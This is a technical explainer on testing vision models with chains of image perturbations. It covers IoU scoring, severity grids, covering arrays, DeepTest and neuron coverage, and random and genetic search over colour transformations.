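# Gradient-free search for chains of image perturbations that make a vision model fail

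## What a perturbation chain is and why its order matters

A perception model is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and predicts something about the scene. Its output may be a class such as "cat", boxes around the cars in a street, or a mask marking every pixel of an object. Developers mostly judge such a model by its accuracy on images that resemble its training images, but in use it also receives images degraded by rain on the lens, motion blur, or grain from low light at night. To measure the effect of such degradation, a tester can use software to degrade images with known correct answers, then compare the model's results on the original and degraded versions.

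A perturbation is one such degradation with its parameters, such as a blur of a given width or noise of a given strength. A chain is several perturbations applied in a stated order. Chains are of interest because bad conditions occur together (a wet evening brings rain, darkness and blur) and because a model that tolerates each of them alone may still fail on the combination. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) used an optimiser to choose which combinations to try, building chains of six perturbations against a model that finds railway tracks.

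This kind of testing is called falsification. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define it as the search for a disturbance that makes a system violate its specification, and call that disturbance a counterexample. Their systems are mostly cars and aircraft moving through time, but the definition also applies here. Suppose a track-finding model is required to keep an average score of 0.6 or higher on 300 test images under every permitted chain. A single permitted chain that lowers the average to 0.4 shows that the model fails the requirement. A search that finds no such chain proves much less. Corso and colleagues write that confidence may grow with further sampling, but a Stanford AI Lab summary of the same work lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when the search has found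 no failure.

The search is black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues also call a system black-box if its inner workings are available but too complex to reason about, as with most large neural networks. Formal proofs about network weights exist for small networks but do not scale to millions or billions of parameters.

### Scoring a mask

For models that output a pixel mask, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). The tester counts the pixels that lie in both the predicted mask and the true one, and divides by the pixels that lie in at least one of them. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) gives the same quantity in terms of hits (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

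IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

If a track covers 12 pixels of a ten-by-ten image and the model marks 10 pixels, 8 of them on the track, there are 8 hits, 2 false alarms and 4 misses, so the IoU is 8/14, or 0.57. On a blurred copy of the image, the model might mark only 6 pixels, 5 of them correctly. That leaves 1 false alarm and 7 misses, so the IoU falls to 5/13, or 0.38. The difference, 0.19, is the deterioration for this image. A search for harmful chains tries to raise the mean deterioration over a set of images.

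The share of correctly labelled pixels shows much less of this difference. It falls only from 94% to 92%, because at least 86 of the 100 pixels are easy background in both runs. IoU does not count that background.

IoU also has weaknesses. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists two that matter for something as thin as a rail: IoU doesn't reflect shape or boundaries, and it falls more for each missed pixel in a small object. Missing one pixel lowers the score of a four-pixel object by a quarter, but that of a hundred-pixel object by only a hundredth. Missing eight pixels along the edge of a track lowers the score as much as missing eight in a gap straight across it, though the two errors would not be equally serious to a train driver.

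If a perturbation moves the contents of the image, as a rotation or an affine warp does, the tester has to move the true mask the same way. Otherwise the score drops even for a model that finds the track perfectly in its new place.

### Noise then blur, blur then noise

Two perturbations are enough to show that order matters. The first adds independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 30 to each pixel of a greyscale image with values from 0 to 255. The second is a 3×3 mean blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the blur comes after the noise, averaging nine independent values divides the noise variance by nine, from 30² = 900 to 100, so the standard deviation falls from 30 to 10.

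If the blur is applied before the noise, it acts only on the clean image, so the noise stays at its full level of 30. If the noise is added first, the blur reduces it to 10, a third of that level.

The scene itself comes out equally soft both ways. Write x for the image, n for the noise and B for the blur. Because a mean blur is linear, the first order gives B(x + n) = Bx + Bn and the second gives Bx + n. The two results share the term Bx and differ only in the noise. They differ in its texture too: after the blur, neighbouring pixels share six of the nine values that went into their averages, so their noise has a correlation of 2/3 and looks blotchy where the raw noise looks grainy. (The calculation leaves out the image border and the cut-off at 0 and 255.)

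Blur followed by noise leaves three times as much noise as the reverse order, so it may be the harder test, but that depends on the model. Some networks may cope with strong grain and have trouble with faint blotches. Both orders have a plausible physical cause. An out-of-focus lens blurs the light before the sensor adds its noise, while smoothing software blurs an image that is already noisy.

Order can also determine whether information is lost. Brightening an image by 80 clips pixels of value 200 and 240 to 255, and darkening it by 80 then turns both into 175, so the difference between them is lost. Darkening first and then brightening returns them to 200 and 240. Order doesn't matter for some other pairs, such as adding a constant brightness and applying a mean blur, as long as no pixel value is clipped at 0 or 255.

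### Counting the chains

Suppose a tester has twelve perturbations and wants chains of six, with no repeats. There are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 665,280 such chains, because there are 924 subsets of six perturbations and each can be applied in 720 different orders. A tester who ignores order tries only one of those 720 orders for each subset.

Strength multiplies the count again. A standard benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tests each type of image corruption at five severity levels. With five levels for each of the twelve perturbations, the numbers grow like this:

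| Perturbations in the chain | Ordered chains | With five severity levels each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 132 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 1,320 | 165,000 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 7,425,000 |
| 5 | 95,040 | 297,000,000 |
| 6 | 665,280 | 10,395,000,000 |

If a chain may repeat a perturbation, the last figure is even larger. The number of possible chains is then the total number of available strengths across all perturbations, raised to the power of the chain's length (Volpi and Murino, 2019, *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*). Here that is 60⁶, or about 47 billion.

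Some perturbations commute, so some of these chains produce identical images, but too few to make testing every chain practical. One evaluation means applying a chain to a whole set of images and scoring the model on all of them. At the 20 images per second that Otte and colleagues report for their set-up, evaluating one chain on 300 images takes 15 seconds, and evaluating every chain in the bottom row of the table would take nearly 5,000 years. Using five fixed levels is also a simplification, because the width of a blur or the angle of the rain can take any value in a range. Testers can choose a shorter list of chains in advance, for instance with a covering array, a small suite in which every combination of values of any two (or three, or more) factors appears at least once. Or they can use the results so far to choose what to try next.

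### Search without a gradient

If the score were a smooth function of the chain's parameters, an optimiser could follow its gradient, which gives, for all parameters at once, the rate at which the score changes when each of them changes a little. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-free optimization methods*, note that doing without gradients typically means lower accuracy, longer computing time or being limited to smaller problems. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) advises against derivative-free methods wherever derivatives can be obtained with a reasonable amount of computation.

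Gradients are often unavailable for chains of perturbations. The choice between fog and padding is discrete, so there is no halfway point at which to measure a slope, and the same is true of the order. Some parameters are whole numbers, such as a blur window 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and the score jumps from one value to the next. The code that draws the rain, compresses the file and rounds every pixel to a whole grey value is another obstacle, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Finally, the model may belong to a supplier who provides only its predictions.

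Contrast and Gaussian blur vary smoothly with their strength, and a tester who holds the model's weights could differentiate through both. Otte and colleagues' broader claim that natural perturbations are in general not differentiable is therefore too strong for single perturbations. It fits better when the optimiser must also pick and order the perturbations, at least without some device that makes those choices continuous. Estimating the slope from small trial changes doesn't solve the problem either. It takes about 20 extra evaluations per step with 20 numerical parameters, and it doesn't work for the choice of a perturbation such as fog, which can't be changed by a small amount.

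A gradient-free optimiser compares scores instead. Nearly all such methods run the same loop:

1. Propose a candidate, that is, a list of settings that a program can decode into a chain. (To encode the order, for instance, give each of the twelve perturbations a number, sort them by it and take the top six.)
2. Score it. Apply the chain to every image in the set, run the model and compute the mean deterioration.
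3. Keep the candidate if it beats the best so far, and let its score influence the next proposal.
4. Stop when the score crosses the failure threshold or the budget of evaluations runs out.

The search loop takes only a few lines of code. Facebook Research's *How to perform optimization*, part of the manual for Nevergrad, the open-source library that Otte and colleagues used, shows one call that requests a candidate, one that reports its score and one that returns the recommended solution. The library's start page, Facebook Research's *Nevergrad*, shows that a search can combine different types of variables. Its toy problem has a continuous number whose best value is 0.2, a whole number from 1 to 12 whose best value is 4, and a choice between two labels. After 100 evaluations, using only the total score of each attempt, the optimiser returned 0.1998, 4 and the correct label.

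Methods differ in how they propose new candidates. Random search draws each one independently of earlier results, which makes it the natural baseline for more sophisticated methods. Evolutionary methods recombine and alter good candidates. Simulated annealing takes a random step from its current candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, a candidate whose cost is higher by d replaces the current one with probability exp(−βd), where β sets how strict the method is. With β = 10, a chain that does 0.1 less damage than the current one replaces it 37% of the time. Accepting worse candidates helps because a search that only moves to better neighbours gets stuck at the first chain that no small change improves, and Corso and colleagues expect many such dead ends in problems of this kind.

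These methods return the most harmful chain they find within the budget, with no guarantee that it is the worst one possible. The survey by Larson and colleagues covers only local optimisation over continuous variables, so its convergence results offer little assurance for a search that also makes discrete choices about which perturbations to apply and in what order.

### Average case and worst case

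Hendrycks and Dietterich separate two meanings of robustness. Let f be a classifier, x an image with true label y, and c a corruption drawn from a set C according to how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is an average over that set:

E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum, taken over small additive changes δ whose size stays below a bound b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

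The average and worst deterioration across chains can differ greatly. If 999 of 1,000 chains lower a model's IoU by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.60, the average deterioration is about 0.021.

Searching for chains combines parts of each definition. It looks for the worst case, as an attacker would, but only among chains of ordinary weather, optics and camera faults. It also averages over images, since Volpi and Murino, like Otte and colleagues, apply the same chain to every image in a set. The result therefore describes conditions in which the model does badly in general, and depends little on any single image. Corso and colleagues treat estimating how often those conditions arise as a separate task, failure probability estimation. Random sampling suits that task because its draws are independent. If 1% of all chains led to failure, 299 independent draws would miss every one of them only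 about 5% of the time. An optimiser's proposals are not independent, so the number of failures it finds, even if zero, cannot be converted into a failure rate in this way.

The attacks behind the second formula change individual pixel values. A colour photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million values, and an attacker can shift each of them by an amount too small to see, usually by following the model's gradient. The resulting image looks untouched, but a camera is unlikely to produce it by itself. A chain has perhaps a few dozen parameters and changes the picture visibly. A model's success on one kind of test is poor evidence about how it will do on the other. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) cites earlier work in which robustness to attacks did not necessarily carry over to random corruption, or the reverse.

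Because the changes are visible, the search needs a limit other than invisibility for the test to be fair. An optimiser that can set the contrast to zero will do so, because every model fails on a uniformly grey image. Volpi and Murino therefore ask that a transformation be content-preserving, meaning that an ideal observer would give the changed image the same label as the original. They could not include such an observer in the search, so they relied on mild transformations and short chains and left the explicit constraint to future work.

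## Testing one or two perturbations at a time: grids, covering arrays and DeepTest

The simplest way to test a perception model on degraded images is to apply one perturbation at a time, at a few fixed strengths, and record the model's score each time. The results form a table called a severity grid, with a row for each perturbation and a column for each severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this approach in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which uses the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five levels each, for a total of 75 test conditions.

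Fog usually hides more of an object than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at level s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

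The model's overall score is the average over all 15 corruptions, in percent, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, scores 76.7, so on an average corruption it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean images it makes only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%). Most of its lead therefore comes from being better at the task in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet once they subtracted each model's clean error. Their grid also gives each model a separate score for each corruption. ResNet-50 scores 57 for brightness but 89 for frosted-glass blur.

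Adding up a model's error rates across the five levels can hide the level at which it breaks. A model with error rates of 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 80% has the same total as one with 40% at every level, though only the first collapses at the top level.

Grids are good for comparing models because everyone uses the same images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set partly to stop researchers from picking the corruptions that suit them. They also ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. An optimiser finds a different worst chain for each model, so results from two searches are harder to compare because they come from different images.

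Benchmark builders still use the same layout. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applies eight corruptions at five levels each to 2,026 images, giving 81,040 image-condition pairs, to test models that outline camouflaged animals. The preprint lists exact strengths for every corruption except rain. For example, the noise has a standard deviation of 8, 16, 24, 32 or 40, and the motion blur is 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels wide. Others cannot reproduce the rain images exactly until the promised code is released.

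Sayem's main score is Dice, which is closely related to IoU. It is twice the overlap of the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. The 10-pixel mask from the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.57, has a Dice of 16/22, or 0.73. SINet-v2 has the best score of the tested models on clean images, and fog barely lowers it, from 0.734 to 0.730. Motion blur lowers it to 0.549 on average and to 0.439 at the highest level.

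Sayem's own model, RobustCODLite, does better under motion blur, averaging 0.614. But Sayem trained it on the same eight types of corruption, at levels 1 to 4, a practice that Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage. The model keeps 92.3% of its clean score across the grid. A version trained without the corruptions keeps 86.5%, slightly less than SINet-v2's 87.7%.

A grid can only find weaknesses to the perturbations in its rows. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation. The lack of combinations matters more here, though a few occur by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich save ImageNet-C's images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noise always comes with some compression, and Sayem's rain includes a mild blur. ImageNet-C's companion set, ImageNet-P,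 does contain long chains, in which most frames slightly alter the frame before, but each chain repeats a single perturbation.

A grid that tests twelve perturbations alone at five levels each has 60 tests and covers none of the 3,300 ordered pairs. Testing each pair separately would take about 14 hours at 15 seconds per evaluation. That is feasible, but a tester can cover the same pairs in much less time by putting several into each test.

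### Covering arrays

Take four perturbations, each of which can be off, mild or strong. There are 81 combinations, but Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that nine tests are enough to include every pair of settings for four factors of this kind. One such suite is:

| Test | Blur | Noise | Rain | Fog |
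|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | mild | mild | mild |
| 3 | off | strong | strong | strong |
| 4 | mild | off | mild | strong |
| 5 | mild | mild | strong | off |
| 6 | mild | strong | off | mild |
| 7 | strong | off | strong | mild |
| 8 | strong | mild | off | strong |
| 9 | strong | strong | mild | off |

In any two columns, all nine pairs of settings appear exactly once. No smaller suite can cover every pair, because blur and noise alone have nine pairs of settings and each test contains only one of them. A suite that covers every pair is called a pairwise suite, or a covering array for pairs. A t-way suite covers every combination of settings for any t factors.

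By the same argument, twelve perturbations at six levels (off and five strengths) need at least 36 tests, against 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, for every combination. The real number is higher. Thirty-six tests would suffice only if every pair appeared exactly once, and with six levels that is impossible for more than three columns. (This follows from Euler's puzzle of the thirty-six officers, which Gaston Tarry settled in 1901.)

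Keeping the number of tests this low has a drawback for images. "Off" is only one of six levels, so a typical test in such a suite would apply about ten of the twelve perturbations at once, and the resulting picture may show nothing a person could recognise. Suppose the tester limits each chain to six perturbations, the length that Otte and colleagues used. There are 66 pairs of perturbations with 25 pairs of strengths each, which makes 1,650 combinations, and a chain of six covers 15 of them. The suite then needs at least 110 tests, which still take less than half an hour of computing.

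If a model passes all nine tests above, then every pair of settings has occurred without causing a failure. Some pairs may still be harmful, because each pair occurs in only one test and the other perturbations in that test may hide its effect. For example, strong noise and mild fog occur together only in test 6, which also includes a mild blur. Blurring the image after adding the noise weakens the noise, so the model may pass a test it would otherwise have failed.

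The nine tests miss most larger combinations. They cover 36 of the 108 possible settings of three perturbations, so they have a two-in-three chance of missing a failure that needs one particular setting of three. Such failures happen on real roads. NIST (2023), the American standards institute, counts three factors in one report of a self-driving car that missed signs and pedestrians: the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun.

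Strengths between the chosen levels also go untested, as they do in a grid. The same method can help choose which photographs to collect. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* describes datasets of practical size that cover every pair of conditions in a driving model's operating domain.

### Pairwise tests on driving models

Combinatorial testing relies on the observation that a failure in ordinary software usually depends on very few factors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues hypothesise that this also holds for neural networks. They tested this on Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, three entries in a contest run by the online school Udacity for models that predict a steering angle from road images. The angle runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees.

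They sorted 5,614 test images into bands of 0.1 by steering angle and drew one image at random from each of the 19 bands that contained any. To each image they applied seven transformations (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and translation), one at a time and with ten values each. They kept only the values that changed every model's prediction by 0.1 or less, which left 16 to 50 of the 70 values per image. A program called ACTS then generated a pairwise suite for each image from these values, with 33 to 126 tests per image and 2,046 in total. The most common suite size was 121, or 11 × 11, presumably because two of the transformations had kept all ten values and could also be left out, which gave each of them 11 options.

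The filter keeps only values that do little on their own, so large errors must come from combinations. For one image, 29 of the 121 combinations moved Autumn's prediction beyond the permitted limit, and 95 moved Chauffeur's. This is good evidence that testing one perturbation at a time is not enough. It is weaker evidence that the transformations interact, because seven changes in the prediction of up to 0.1 each could add up to 0.7 without any interaction. The correct steering angle may also change when the image is rotated or shifted.

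To avoid that last problem, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also counted the tests on which the three models disagreed. Over all 19 images, the gap between the highest and lowest prediction exceeded 0.1 in 1,732 of the 2,046 tests (85%), and 0.3 in 662 (32%). But the models also disagree on unaltered images. The paper gives predictions for only one original image, and they are −0.76, −0.62 and −0.83. They differ by up to 0.21, so this image would count as a failure at a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 even unaltered.

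Every test applied its transformations in the same order, which happens to be alphabetical. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that other orders had minimal impact on the predictions, but they give no figures.

### Covering the order as well

An ordinary covering array specifies what goes into each test but not the order. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) introduced the sequence covering array, which covers order, in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. Each row lists all the events in some order, and for any t events, every possible ordering appears in at least one row, though the events need not be next to each other. Their example was a confidential system in which people connect five peripherals to a laptop by hand, and some connections may fail unless another device is already connected.

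Two rows are enough to cover every pair of perturbations in both orders. The first row lists the twelve perturbations in any order, and the second lists them in reverse. Blur then comes before noise in one row and after it in the other, and the same is true of any other two.

Triples need at least six rows, because three events have six orders and each row contains only one of them. For four events a, b, c and d, these six rows are enough: adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba and dacb. For larger sets, Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It draws a pool of random orderings, keeps the one that contains the most triples not yet covered, adds the reverse of that ordering, and repeats. For twelve events it needs 16 rows to cover all triples and 86 to cover all sets of four. Their tests of triples on the laptop system found several errors that no pair of events could explain, so a two-row suite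 would have missed them.

NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* explains why the events need not be adjacent. In the failure reports its researchers reviewed, failures generally depended on one event happening at some point before another. Similarly, a step that clips an image's highlights can still matter several steps later, because no later step can restore them.

Sequence covering arrays do not fit perturbation chains directly. Every row contains every event, so with twelve perturbations each row would be a chain of all twelve. The events also have no strength, since a device is either connected or not. Younis proposes a combined design, the multi-valued sequence covering array, that covers both order and values. He warns that constructing either kind of array is already NP-hard, so no known method finds the smallest one quickly in every case.

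The minimum cost of such a design is easy to work out for chains of six from twelve perturbations at five strengths. Divide the number of ordered combinations by the number that fit into one chain:

| Perturbations per combination | Ordered combinations with strengths | Contained in one chain of six | Fewest chains | Time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,300 | 15 | 220 | 55 minutes |
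| 3 | 165,000 | 20 | 8,250 | 34 hours |
| 4 | 7,425,000 | 15 | 495,000 | 86 days |

These are lower bounds. A real suite would need more chains because some combinations would appear in more than one chain. Even so, testing every pair at every strength and in both orders takes little time. Testing triples is feasible for those willing to wait, but testing sets of four is impractical for most testers.

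The main advantage of covering arrays over search is that the tester knows which combinations the suite will contain before running the model. An optimiser with the same 220 evaluations may spend most of them on variants of one bad chain and never try half of the pairs. If it finds no failure, the tester has no list of what it has ruled out. But the optimiser may find a failure that needs five particular perturbations at strengths between the grid levels, which a pairwise suite would contain only by luck.

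A tester can get some of the benefits of both covering arrays and optimisation. The tester can count afterwards how many pairs of values any set of tests covered, including the candidates an optimiser tried. In an example from NIST's slides, four tests of four on-off factors cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, combine covering arrays with falsification search in simulated driving, where some settings are discrete and others continuous.

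### DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test steering models. It combines image transformations two at a time and uses the network's internal activations to decide which results to keep. They tried it on the Udacity entries Chauffeur, Rambo and Epoch.

The quantity it tries to raise is neuron coverage, an idea borrowed from ordinary software testing, where a tester checks what share of the lines of code the tests have run. A neuron counts as active if its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2 for at least one test image. Neuron coverage is the number of active neurons divided by the total. The search works as follows:

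1. Put the original images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Choose a first transformation. If some have already worked on this image, take the next of those; otherwise draw one at random. Draw the second transformation and both strengths at random.
3. Apply both transformations and run the model on the result.
4. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image has activated, save it as a test, remember the two transformations, and put the new image on the stack. If it doesn't, count a failed try.
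5. After a set number of failed tries, take the next image from the stack. Stop when the stack is empty.

Successful images return to the stack, so later rounds can each apply two more transformations to them, building chains of four, six or more. The search doesn't check whether a person could still see the road.

Tian and colleagues call this search greedy, while Otte and colleagues call it random. Greedy describes the whole algorithm better, because it keeps an image only if coverage rises and tries successful transformations first. Otte and colleagues may call it random because its proposals are mostly random. The search tries to increase neuron coverage and never uses the steering error to choose its next step, so if coverage has little to do with error, the search is not much better than random at finding failures. It is also not black-box, because it needs to read the activity of the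 neurons.

To decide whether the model steers wrongly on a new image, Tian and colleagues assume that the right angle is the one that a human recorded for the original. They accept a prediction if

(human angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance. Their main results use λ = 5. How strict that is depends on a figure that the literature reports in two ways. Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, which would allow errors of up to √0.3 = 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list the same 0.06 for the same model as the square root of the MSE, and they write that the contest ranked its entries by that measure. If they are right, the limit is 0.13, or a little over 3 degrees.

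At λ = 5, Tian and colleagues report 6,339 errors. They checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms:

| Images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Stacked by the search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog and gives 821 for the stacked images, but the figures by model add up to the totals shown here.)

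Almost two-thirds of all the errors come from a single combination, Rambo in fog, so the total is a poor measure of the effect of stacking. The search produced 1,339 stacked images from 100 originals, and if the 820 errors refer to that set, as seems likely, the models steered wrongly on 61% of it. The table's rows for single transformations and stacked images are not comparable, however. For single transformations, Tian and colleagues left out any setting that changed the model's average error by more than 0.03, because the right steering angle might have changed as well. They could not apply this filter to stacked images, where several transformations act together. They also did not stack the same transformations at random for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 820 errors the guidance helped to find.

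The failures were still useful for training. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of the rain and fog images, its error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, and on rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07.

### Does neuron coverage lead to failures?

DeepTest is good at increasing neuron coverage, the measure it optimises. For Chauffeur, its 254 images with stacked transformations activated 88% of the neurons in the part of the network that processes images, while 7,000 images with one transformation each, made from the same 100 originals, activated 75%. For Epoch, the figures were 51% and 41%. But in the largest part of Rambo, the original images already activated 97% of the neurons, and the search raised that only to 98%, so coverage is of little use there for choosing between candidates.

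Tian and colleagues defend neuron coverage by showing that it varies with the steering angle, from which they infer that higher coverage means more varied behaviour. The evidence is weak, because the rank correlation is 0.78 for Epoch but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. The last two are statistically significant, but they are tiny and have the opposite sign. Even a strong correlation with the angle would not show that coverage rises when the model steers wrongly.

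Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the link more directly by repeating and extending an earlier study by Yan and colleagues with nine image classifiers and four datasets. They retrained models on images that had raised coverage and, separately, on images that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. Attacks that follow the model's gradient also found more failures than DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that applies both pixel changes and transformations such as rotation and blur. Yang, Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who added a reward for neuron coverage to a gradient attack and found that this made the attack worse at causing errors.

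Coverage-guided tools do find failures that gradient attacks miss. Retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found, nor did retraining on DeepHunter's images repair those from the gradient attacks. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to rotation and blur, which the gradient attacks cannot apply, but Yang and colleagues saw the same result when they limited DeepHunter to differentiable changes. Coverage may not be the reason for DeepHunter's success, however, since images that did not raise coverage were just as useful for retraining. These studies also judge a model mainly by its resistance to small adversarial changes, so they are only indirect evidence about rain, blur and other visible degradation.

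Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared pairwise suites with DeepTest using only neuron coverage. They randomly sampled each suite to match the number of DeepTest images. The samples covered more neurons than the DeepTest images for 18 of 19 original images on Rambo and for all 19 on Chauffeur. But the DeepTest images had only one transformation each. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left out DeepTest's guided search because its images may not be valid, and they left a comparison with random testing to future work. Given Yang and colleagues' results, higher neuron coverage is little reason to expect more failures.

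Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 studies in this field. They say the field assumes that greater coverage makes errors more likely to turn up, but they list the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. A tester who has labelled images can avoid this problem by scoring each candidate chain on how much it raises the model's error.

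## Random and evolutionary search over colour transformations

Volpi and Murino searched for the chains of image perturbations that lower a model's accuracy the most. They tested the search on classifiers of digits and photographs, a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, and a ready-made face detector. They also compared generating chains at random with generating them using a genetic algorithm.

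### The search problem

The search starts from a list of pairs, each consisting of one transformation and one strength, such as "contrast, ×0.6". A chain of length N, which Volpi and Murino call a transformation tuple, is any sequence of N pairs from the list, and the same pair may appear more than once. Given a classifier M and a set D of labelled images, the task is to find the chain T that makes this fraction as small as possible:

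f(T) = (number of images x in D for which M(T(x)) is the true label) / (number of images in D)

Here f is the accuracy of the model M after T has altered every image. For street scenes, f is the share of correctly labelled pixels. M can be a black box. This is a combinatorial optimisation problem because a chain is a selection from a finite list.

The full list has ten transformations. Autocontrast, sharpness, brightness, colour saturation, contrast and solarising have 20 strengths each. Shifts of the red, green and blue channels have 30 each, and conversion to grey has one. That makes 120 + 90 + 1 = 211 pairs of transformation and strength, which give 211³ = 9,393,931 chains of three and 211⁵, or about 418 billion, chains of five. None of these transformations moves anything in the image, so the true masks don't need to change.

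Only the digit experiment used all 211 pairs. The supplement to *Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) lists 190 pairs for photographs and street scenes, omitting solarising and grey, and 191 for faces, omitting only solarising. The digit experiment used chains of three, so no experiment searched the full 418 billion chains. The largest spaces held about 250 billion.

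The supplement also gives the ranges. Contrast runs from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original. On a scale of 0 to 255, the channel shifts go up to 120 in either direction in three of the four experiments and up to 30 in the fourth. A chain may repeat a step, so a longer chain can also change the image more. For example, reducing contrast to 0.6 times its current value three times leaves 22% of the original contrast, and doing so five times leaves 8%.

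Solarising alters images more than its small threshold range, at most 20, suggests. It inverts every pixel value above the threshold. MNIST images show white handwritten digits on a black background, so a threshold of 10 turns the white strokes black and leaves the background black. Little more than the grey edges of the strokes remains.

### Random search

The simpler of the two algorithms has one setting, the number of draws K:

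1. Set the lowest accuracy so far to 1.
2. Draw a chain, with every possible chain equally likely.
3. Apply it to all the images and measure the model's accuracy.
4. If the accuracy is the lowest so far, store it with its chain.
5. Go back to step 2 until K draws are complete.

On average, a fraction 1/(K + 1) of all chains do more damage than the best of K independent draws, whatever the size of the space. After 10,000 draws from the 9.4 million digit chains, about 940 chains on average do more damage than the best one drawn. After 1,000 draws from 248 billion chains, about 250 million do.

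Random search also shows roughly how common harmful chains are. Volpi and Murino plotted the accuracy of an MNIST classifier under 10,000 random chains. The classifier withstood a large share of them, but a small number lowered its accuracy drastically.

### The genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of chains and makes new ones out of the most harmful. Volpi and Murino used a population of ten and a mutation rate of 0.1 throughout:

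1. Draw ten chains at random and measure the accuracy f under each.
2. Selection: draw two groups of five parents from the ten, with probabilities proportional to 1/f.
3. Crossover: pair each parent in one group with a parent in the other. For each pair, draw a cutting point n between 1 and N, and swap everything after step n. The five pairs produce ten children.
4. Mutation: go through every step of every child and, with probability 0.1, replace it with a random pair from the list.
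5. Measure f for the ten children, which replace the whole population. Store the most harmful chain found so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for K generations.

With a population of P, this takes P(K + 1) evaluations, so 99 generations of ten chains cost 1,000.

Selection is weak at first. A chain that lowers accuracy to 0.90 is 1.1 times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves it at 0.99. Selection becomes stronger once the search finds a chain that lowers accuracy to 0.30, which is three times as likely to become a parent as the one at 0.90.

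Here is a made-up crossover of two three-step chains, with the cut after the first step:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | red +120 | colour ×1.4 | sharpness ×0.6 |
| Parent B | convert to grey | contrast ×0.6 | blue −120 |
| Child 1 | red +120 | contrast ×0.6 | blue −120 |
| Child 2 | convert to grey | colour ×1.4 | sharpness ×0.6 |

Child 1 raises red and lowers blue, so it tints the image more heavily than either parent. The colour step strengthened the red tint in parent A, but it has no effect in child 2 because the image has already been converted to grey.

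If the cut falls after the last step, nothing is swapped and the children are copies of their parents. With three steps this happens a third of the time, and mutation leaves 73% of those copies unchanged (0.9³). So about a quarter of the children repeat a chain the search has already scored, and the count P(K + 1) includes these repeats.

Crossover also keeps every step in its position, so the algorithm can't easily try the same steps in a different order. A step can appear in a new position only if another parent already has it there or mutation draws that exact pair. The chance of that mutation is 0.1 × 1/211, or one in 2,110.

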